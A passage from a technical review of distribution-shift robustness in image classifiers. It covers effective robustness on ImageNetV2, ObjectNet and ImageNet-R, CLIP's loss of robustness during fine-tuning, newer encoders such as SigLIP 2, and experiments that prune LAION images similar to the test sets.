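Besides the standard models, the collection included 86 models with some robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, altered training images or changes to the network's design, and 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet. (These counts add up to 194, not 204, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Most of the interventions gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Many worked well on the synthetic changes they were designed for, but this was a poor predictor of their robustness to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on artificially corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

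Extra training data sometimes helped. The table gives five examples, with effective robustness measured on ImageNetV2.

| Model | Additional training data | ImageNet accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 88.3% | +1.1 |
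| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 (wider) | The full ImageNet collection | 84.8% | −1.4 |

These gains are small compared with the accuracy models lose on ImageNetV2. The baseline predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a model as accurate as the EfficientNet-L2, and the EfficientNet-L2 actually dropped 7.5. The ResNet-152 has the highest ρ in the table, but its ImageNet accuracy is about two points below that of an ordinary ResNet-152, so its ρ is measured against a lower predicted accuracy.

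The amount of data can't fully explain why some models are above the line, because one model trained on the JFT images is above it and another is slightly below. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as one thirty-second of the images and others with only 500, 250 or 125 classes. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the same line, so more data of the same kind seems to move a model along it. Being above the line probably has to do with how a model's additional data differs from ImageNet, but these experiments could not test that directly.

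Results on ImageNet-R were much more encouraging. Some models trained on extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness there, perhaps because their training images already included renditions. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. Combined with AugMix, it gave 11.2 points on ImageNet-R without extra data, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. One network trained against adversarial attacks had 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7. The evidence that interventions rarely help is therefore strong for new collections of photographs but much weaker for changes of artistic style.

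### How widely the linear trend holds

To check whether ImageNet was a special case, Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern on other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. They scaled the axes with the probit, a function similar to the logit. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, fell on nearly perfect lines when tested on four other sets of pictures with the same kinds of object, with R² values between 0.991 and 0.997. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same lines as neural networks. Longer training, larger training sets and different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

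The trend was less regular for wildlife photographs from camera traps at new locations. The R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. The effect of pretraining on the relation between the two accuracies therefore depends on the dataset.

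Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which a classifier has to detect breast cancer. Its shifted images come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Accuracy at the training hospitals had no useful linear relationship with accuracy at the new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

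Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, and the pictures of each form a round Gaussian cloud in a space of *d* dimensions, with centres at **μ** and −**μ** and a spread of σ. A linear classifier with weight vector **θ** has the accuracy

acc_ref = Φ(**θ**·**μ** / (σ‖**θ**‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and its inverse is the probit. Now let the shift multiply the centres by *a*, move them a distance *r* in a random direction **u**, and multiply the spread by *c*. Substituting the new centres and spread gives

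probit(acc_shift) = (*a*/*c*) · probit(acc_ref) + (*r*/(*c*σ)) · cos(**θ**, **u**).

The cosine of the angle between **θ** and a random direction is usually about 1/√*d*, which is tiny when *d* is large. Neglecting it leaves a straight line with slope *a*/*c*, the same line for every classifier.

This works only if **θ** is independent of the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break that condition, because the data may contain information about the shift, and the model may then lie above the line. The argument also requires the clouds to keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Real photographs don't form Gaussian clouds, so we can't use the theory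 to predict which test sets will show a line, but this experiment suggests that the theory identifies one real cause.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

A negative correlation is more troubling than a weak one, because the most accurate model on the reference set is then a poor choice for the shifted set. This can happen when a cue helps in one set but misleads in the other. If cows usually stand on grass in the reference photographs and on sand in the shifted ones, a classifier that relies more on grass will be more accurate on the reference set but less accurate on the shifted one.

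Teney, Oh and colleagues found such a trade-off on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten copies of one network design, each pretrained from a different random start, and retrained only the final layer for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained groups of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. Among final layers built on the same pretrained network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one often rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the familiar hospitals came with losses at the new one.

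Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of the models those studies chose. When they plotted only their conventionally trained models with ten passes through the data, and put all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. The trade-off is easiest to see in the models trained with the penalty, and without it the differences in reference accuracy are small. But the penalty is not essential, as they also used standard training methods on five other datasets and found inverse relations of varying strength on four of them.

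Teney and colleagues also collect cases from other researchers. Kaplun and colleagues found a subset of CIFAR-10 images on which classifiers do worse as their overall accuracy improves. Liang and colleagues found curves that fall and then rise in data with distinct subgroups. After the paper's first release, Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings than earlier studies and found more varied relations than a single line.

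This doesn't overturn the close fit that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2, but it does make it risky to choose between versions of a model by reference accuracy alone, particularly versions from different stages of one training run. For example, fine-tuning made Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP model more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on the shifted sets.

### Baselines for models trained on other data

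Zero-shot CLIP models lie far above the line fitted to ImageNet-trained networks. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue that this comparison favours CLIP. ImageNet accuracy measures how well an ImageNet-trained network does on the kind of data it was trained on, but for CLIP the same test is already a distribution shift. CLIP's ImageNet score is therefore low relative to its general ability, so the line predicts too little accuracy on shifted data and CLIP's actual accuracy looks surprisingly high.

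If this is right, the advantage should reverse when the reference set favours the other group of models. Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. The models and shifted images were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal came from the choice of reference set.

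Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies at once, one for each source of training data:

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*).

Here *x* is accuracy on ImageNet and *y* is accuracy on a test set from the other source. The baseline is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance in percentage points above or below it. YFCC and LAION are collections of captioned web images without class labels, so Shi and colleagues made the extra test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on the captioned images, and on mixtures of the two.

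For the comparison with LAION, the table shows average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A.

| Models | ρ with ImageNet as the only reference | ρ with both references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION images | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| LAION-trained CLIP from the OpenCLIP project | +22.6 | +1.3 |
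| CLIP pretrained on LAION, then fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.3 | +2.0 |

The single-reference figures are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, who fitted their line to standard models only. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all 107 models in the comparison, including the LAION ones, so it runs between the groups, with the ImageNet models below it. With both references, the difference of about 11 points between the top two rows disappears. For the YFCC models, the average falls from 2.6 points to 0.8.

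A second predictor almost always improves a regression's fit to its own data, but the improvement on ImageNet-R was very large, with R² rising from 0.22 to 0.98. The OpenCLIP models are a better check, because Shi and colleagues did not use them in the fit. The average prediction error for these models fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. The low average in the table includes ImageNet-R, where an advantage of 7.5 points remains unexplained.

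In the bottom row of the table, fine-tuned LAION models have lost the advantage of zero-shot ones when ImageNet is the only reference, but they are slightly above the plane when both references are used. With both, fine-tuning no longer appears to reduce effective robustness, which complicates the usual account of fine-tuning. This result is tentative because the rows don't cover exactly the same models and the fine-tuned models' figures varied between test sets, from +7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch to −2.3 on ObjectNet.

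Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has practical limits. It requires a test set from each model's training data, and OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data. It assumes that ImageNet and the web collection are closer to each other than either is to the shifted sets. It is also unclear what counts as a model's training data after its weights are averaged with another model's, which is a common step in robust fine-tuning.

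The two baselines are also useful for different purposes. If CLIP recognises sketches well because it learned more about images in general from web data, its accuracy on a web test set will reflect some of that knowledge, and measuring robustness against the plane will subtract the effect. That is appropriate for testing whether CLIP's training method is especially good at producing robustness. But someone who needs a classifier for sketches still benefits from the broader data, whatever the plane predicts.

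In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) keep ImageNet as their only reference set, though they accept that the differences between models largely disappear with a different reference set. They do so because they want to explain why most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than fine-tuned or supervised ones when measured from ImageNet. They also report a measure that needs no fitted line, the average accuracy on the five shifted sets divided by ImageNet accuracy. For each network design, zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust on both measures, followed by fine-tuned models and then networks trained only on ImageNet. This last group typically kept less than half of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

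This agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the line. It doesn't answer Shi and colleagues' objection, because the ratio still divides by ImageNet accuracy and so favours a model that scores lower on ImageNet after training on something else. Relative robustness avoids the dispute because it compares one model's accuracy on the shifted data before and after fine-tuning, without a reference set.

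## Zero-shot CLIP and the loss of its advantage during fine-tuning

In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the shifted sets twice, first zero-shot and then with a final layer fitted to ImageNet. For comparison, they used a ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-101 both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so a difference in ImageNet accuracy can't explain their different scores on the shifted sets.

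| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 32.5% | 73.3% | 71.8% |

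Zero-shot CLIP outperforms the ResNet-101 on every shifted test set, by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and by 35 to 75 points on the others. The largest gap, on ImageNet-A, exaggerates the difference because the images in that set were chosen because ResNet-50s misclassified them, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead is still 32 points.

CLIP's score on ObjectNet depends partly on the class names used in the captions. The 70.0% in the table was obtained with ImageNet's names, and Wortsman and colleagues note that ObjectNet's own names raise it by 2.3 points. Training with text is probably not the main reason for CLIP's lead, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures and their captions follow roughly the same trend as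 ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

For the second test, Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but lowered it on the other four shifted sets, with losses ranging from 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) to 4.7 (ImageNet-R). Average accuracy fell by 3.3 points over those four sets, and by 1.5 points with ImageNetV2 included.

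In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI presents fitting a classifier on ImageNet as a test of what it calls the "cheating hypothesis", the idea that networks trained on a benchmark do well on it the way a student can pass an exam by studying only past papers. Fitting the classifier was the equivalent of studying for ImageNet, and the classifier did no better than zero-shot CLIP on average across seven other test sets (the usual five and two made of video frames).

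The ImageNetV2 result shows that the comparison with cheating is only partly right. The classifier had learned something that also helped with new photographs, as long as people had gathered and labelled them in nearly the same way as ImageNet's. Some of that may be knowledge of how ImageNet uses its class names. A classifier fitted to labelled pictures doesn't need good names, but a zero-shot classifier does. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the standard zero-shot test replaces the WordNet names with others that work better.

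Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own code and added full fine-tuning. Their zero-shot scores differ slightly from the original ones.

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Change after training the final layer only | Change after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | +8.6 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | +5.3 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | −3.7 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | −2.2 | −3.0 |
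| ObjectNet | 69.1% | −1.9 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | −1.6 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | −0.8 | −4.8 |

Training only the final layer and full fine-tuning both reduce accuracy on the same four test sets. Full fine-tuning gains one more point than final-layer training on each of ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but loses another 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and almost 11 on ImageNet-A. The two methods differ little on ImageNet Sketch.

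The size of the loss also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found that raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and reduced accuracy on the shifted sets by 8. Two runs of ten epochs (passes through the training data), with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁶ and 3·10⁻⁵, differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so someone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy alone would not see the loss.

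### Effective robustness at every epoch

These experiments compare a model before and after training. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) also measured effective robustness after every epoch in between. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the baseline line predicts.

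The study used two groups of models. The first was six networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, three ResNets, a VGG-11 and a Wide ResNet. These were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar pictures. The second was Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets that Google pretrained on the standard ImageNet dataset, the full ImageNet collection, or its own JFT collection. The JFT versions were fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, and one of them was also tested on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

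In every case, effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak partway through training, and then declined. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, it had almost disappeared by the end of training. The JFT model that lost its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Larger networks generally had higher peaks.

Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any point in training. The evidence is strongest on CIFAR-10, where Andreassen and colleagues trained all six architectures from both random and pretrained weights. On ImageNet, limited compute restricted them to a single run of the randomly initialised BiT network. They trained all of that network's weights but only the final layer of the pretrained BiT models, so their ImageNet results for pretrained models apply to linear probes. On CIFAR-10, training only the final layer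 and fine-tuning the whole network gave about the same effective robustness, but full fine-tuning reached higher final accuracy.

The rise at the beginning is partly a product of the measure, as Andreassen and colleagues show in an appendix. The baseline predicts a small drop in accuracy for very poor and very good models and a larger one for models in between. Their fitted line for ImageNetV2 is

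logit(β) = 0.9225 · logit(*x*) − 0.4896.

By this formula, a model that is always exactly as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet has an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 12.9 points at 60%, and 7.7 points at 90%. Its effective robustness therefore rises and falls even though it is never less accurate on the new pictures. To remove this effect, Andreassen and colleagues divided each model's effective robustness by the value for this hypothetical model. The peak moved, and the resulting fraction mostly declined throughout training, so the decline is better established than the rise.

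A model can have high effective robustness without being trained on text. Andreassen and colleagues matched ImageNet's classes to similar JFT classes by hand, so that a BiT model could classify ImageNet images without training on them. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below that of the best zero-shot CLIP model, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same. CLIP with a linear probe had no effective robustness. They conclude that much of CLIP's high effective robustness comes from zero-shot classification itself.

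### The effect of the data

Peak effective robustness depends on both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1 with BiT networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT. The peak rose with the number of pretraining images, then levelled off, and was highest at 32 million images. They suspect it levelled off because every network had the same number of pretraining steps, too few to benefit from the larger datasets.

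For the two larger network sizes, peak robustness was highest after pretraining on JFT and lowest after pretraining on ordinary ImageNet. The smallest network did not follow this pattern, and the researchers have no explanation for the exception. Another comparison fine-tuned two networks on CIFAR-10 after pretraining both on the full ImageNet collection. The one that had also trained on the 1,000-class version before fine-tuning had a peak about one point lower. Intermediate training on narrower data can thus reduce robustness on a later task.

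To study the effect of the fine-tuning data, they ranked CIFAR-10's training pictures by C-score, a measure of how easily networks learn to classify a picture correctly. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest pictures, the 5,000 hardest, or 5,000 chosen at random, with equal numbers from each class. The hard pictures gave the highest effective robustness, even when the network started from random weights, but they also gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the randomly chosen ones. Hard pictures may resemble those in CIFAR-10.1 more closely, or they may simply be more varied. They ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little.

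### Images that no other model got right

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every standard model in their comparison had misclassified. The BiT model with the highest ImageNet accuracy while still effectively robust got 237 of these images (10%) right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The 237 images are only about half a percent of the whole test set, but random guessing on the commonly misclassified images would have got only two or three right. They came from 198 classes, with no more than three from any one class, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern when they inspected them.

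They also compared models in pairs using the *dominance probability*, the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. For two models with accuracies of 70% and 80%, this is zero if the better model is right wherever the weaker one is, and 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, if their mistakes are independent. Standard ImageNet models largely agree on which images are hard, so their values are lower than those of zero-shot CLIP and BiT at its peak.

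Mania and Sra proved that accuracies on two test sets fall approximately on a line if dominance probabilities are low and the distributions are close in a certain technical sense. Andreassen and colleagues found that effectively robust models meet the second condition but not the first, which helps to explain why they lie off the baseline. High dominance probabilities don't guarantee effective robustness, however. CLIP with a linear probe still had higher dominance probabilities than standard models, although its effective robustness was close to zero.

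### Remedies that failed

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high until the end of training:

- *Replaying the pretraining data.* Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept it at 63%, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 disappeared as before, even with 100 batches of ImageNet pictures for every batch from CIFAR-10.
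- *Keeping the old final layer.* They matched CIFAR-10's ten classes to ImageNet classes so that the network could start with its pretrained final layer. This made no significant difference, with or without replay.
- *Penalising changes to that layer.* A weak penalty on moving the final layer's weights did not help. A strong one prevented the network from reaching high accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- *Changing the difficulty of the pictures.* Gradually removing the easy pictures had no effect. Switching to hard ones at the end raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

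The replay result is the most informative because it shows that forgetting the pretraining task can't be the whole explanation. The network kept most of its ability on ImageNet but was still no more robust on CIFAR-10.1. However, all four remedies were tested on CIFAR-10 with networks that had no text encoder, and the penalty was applied only to the final layer, so the results are weak evidence about what would work for CLIP on ImageNet.

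Stopping training when effective robustness peaks does not help much either. Accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 was still rising at that point, so the network was less accurate on both sets than it became with further training.

### Two different losses

Papers on this subject often say that fine-tuning reduces robustness. This can mean that accuracy on the shifted set falls, or that it rises while effective robustness falls.

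On ImageNetV2, CLIP's effective robustness fell as its accuracy rose. Zero-shot CLIP has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, for which the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2, almost exactly ResNet-101's score. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points. With the linear classifier, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 85.4%, for which the line predicts 75.8% on ImageNetV2, and CLIP scored 75.9%. Its effective robustness is now only 0.1 points, but its ImageNetV2 accuracy is 5.8 points higher than before, so the fitted model is the better choice for photographs like these.

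When researchers fitted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy fell on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Its effective robustness fell even more, because the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score had risen. Most robust fine-tuning methods try to prevent the drop in accuracy on such datasets.

The loss depends on the starting point of fine-tuning as well as the test set. Andreassen and colleagues' networks usually began with a random final layer, so they had almost no accuracy to lose on any test set. Their JFT model's accuracy on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet rose to about 60% and levelled off. Zero-shot CLIP starts with a working final layer and 88.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R. The difference in starting point may also explain why the learning rate had little effect in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments but a large one in those of Wortsman and colleagues. Andreassen and colleagues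 varied it only on CIFAR-10, where the shifted set is a repeat collection like ImageNetV2, and repeat collections don't show the second kind of loss.

### Zero-shot scores of newer encoders

At least one model now combines high effective robustness with high accuracy, though Andreassen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no known model did. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Google DeepMind, trained on 10 billion web images with text in 109 languages. The training resembles CLIP's, but the model judges separately whether each image and text match, and it also learns other tasks, such as writing captions.

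| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| The same model with a linear classifier | 85.4% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| SigLIP 2, large, zero-shot | 83.5% | 77.8% | 84.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest, zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% |

The largest SigLIP 2 model is almost as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP with its fitted classifier, but 3.9 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 and nearly 22 on ObjectNet. Different class names could account for only a small part of the ObjectNet gap. The line used above predicts 75.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet, so this model has 4.6 points of effective robustness. The smaller SigLIP 2 Large, whose image encoder has 303 million parameters, about as many as CLIP's, is also more accurate than the fitted CLIP on both shifted sets, so the advantage doesn't depend on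 the largest model's billion parameters.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that an encoder from Meta has an average zero-shot accuracy of 86.6% over six sets (ImageNet and the usual five). The original CLIP averages 73.8%, so Meta's encoder makes roughly half as many errors.

Some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the test. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, newer models score 83–85% on ImageNet's validation images but 91–93% on a cleaner version, which suggests that about half of their apparent errors come from doubtful images or labels. ImageNetV2 copied ImageNet's procedure and probably has similar faults, so models can likely improve on it by well under the 20 points that SigLIP 2's score leaves. On ObjectNet, the largest SigLIP 2 model scores 7 points below the roughly 95% that humans scored in the pilot study. These sets can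 still separate good models from weaker ones, but differences of a point or two near the top may be due more to the labels than to how good the models are.

Higher zero-shot scores leave less room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning took the original CLIP to 86.2%, only 1.2 points above what the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches with no ImageNet training. Accuracy on the shifted sets can also fall further during fine-tuning, because it starts higher.

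Further training doesn't always cause such losses. The Perception Encoder team fine-tuned an unfinished version of their model on 17 million captioned videos. Its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 83.7% on ImageNet, from 77.8% to 79.0% on ImageNetV2, and from 85.8% to 87.5% on ObjectNet. The videos were more varied than ImageNet's photographs and the team trained on captions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the variety or the captions prevented a loss of accuracy.

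The same team also improved shifted accuracy without adding to its 2.3 billion pretraining images. Several changes to training raised the six-set average more than accuracy on ImageNet alone. A final stage of training on larger images added 1.4 points to the average and 0.5 to ImageNet. Random cropping, brightness changes and mirroring added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. But the team tracked accuracy on the shifted sets while developing this training method, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on equally difficult images that weren't used in development.

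## Whether the test sets are still unfamiliar to models trained on the web

Researchers built the shifted test sets to test networks trained only on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings or embroidered images. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which probably included many sketches and cartoons and perhaps some of the test images. Its high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that it recognises objects in styles absent from its training data, or just that its training data included many sketches. Several teams have trained CLIP models from scratch on controlled data to find out which.

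### Captions, prompts, training objective or data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive training objective. Earlier studies, including one by Taori and colleagues, had ruled out the number of images.

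To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels.

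The caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but on most shifted sets both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted set. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Half a million captions may be too few to train a good text encoder, but starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy without raising effective robustness.

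Fang and colleagues then did the opposite, keeping varied web images but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started with an image encoder trained by SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches differently altered copies of the same picture without using text. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one class, and trained the encoder to predict that class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

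Prompts made little difference to robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, including templates made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy, as random guessing does. Contrastive training on ImageNet images without text also gave little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help indirectly, by making varied, unlabelled images usable for training. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters most, but weaker evidence about diversity, because the team did not measure or vary it separately. The models in the experiments were also far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the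 cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

Crabbé and colleagues found that in most of the robust zero-shot models they examined, a few of the numbers in each image vector are far larger than the rest. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have no such outliers, and neither do CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures and captions. These CLIP models did represent many distinct visual concepts, as robust CLIP models do, so learning from language seems to enrich a model's features without making it robust.

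### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Training on web images could help a network on these test sets by teaching it general features, or by including pictures very similar to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found that LAION contained near-duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch drawings, about 3% of the set, while ImageNet's own training images contained near-duplicates of only 18. LAION also contained near-duplicates of about 1% of ImageNet-R, but of only 24 ImageNetV2 pictures, 5 ImageNet-A pictures and no ObjectNet pictures.

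The similarity of two pictures here is the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the drawings that had no close match in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy there. The similar pictures may not have caused the higher accuracy, since common kinds of drawing may also be easier to recognise.

They therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test image *t*, they found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image *z*, and deleted every LAION image *x* for which

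*s*(*t*, *x*) > max *s*(*t*, *z*).

Suppose a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest ImageNet picture. Every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to the sketch is then deleted, so LAION no longer contains anything closer to the sketch than ImageNet does.

The team started with a version of LAION that had repeated images removed, leaving about 200 million, and added the ImageNet training set. They trained a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from scratch on each version of the data.

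| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | None | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 22.7% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% | 45.1% | 23.4% |
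| Pruned against all six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Pruning the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the pruned model was still about 30 points ahead. By this estimate, the pruned images account for only about 15% of CLIP's original lead. Pruning against ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A removed fewer than 300,000 images each time and made almost no difference.

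These results make it very unlikely that CLIP does well mainly because it has seen the test images or close copies of them, but they don't show that it can classify sketches without having seen any. For a test sketch of a dog, pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues make this point and leave open whether CLIP can learn to recognise sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

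The pruning also matched LAION to ImageNet only on how similar the closest training picture was to each test image. Just outside the cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION data had 8.9 million images and ImageNet had 131,000. The model trained on the pruned data therefore still had far more pictures moderately similar to the test drawings.

### Training on photographs only

The next experiment, by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024), removed the style altogether. They defined a rendition as a picture with simplified or flat textures, such as a sketch, painting or graphic, and a natural image as one that keeps fine texture. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the other 200 million. They accepted a label only at a confidence level where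 98% of such labels were correct on a validation set. They kept 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions and discarded the rest.

At this threshold, at least 7.9% of LAION's images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. The data that the earlier experiment pruned against all six test sets still contained at least 11 million renditions, which helps explain why the pruning did so little harm.

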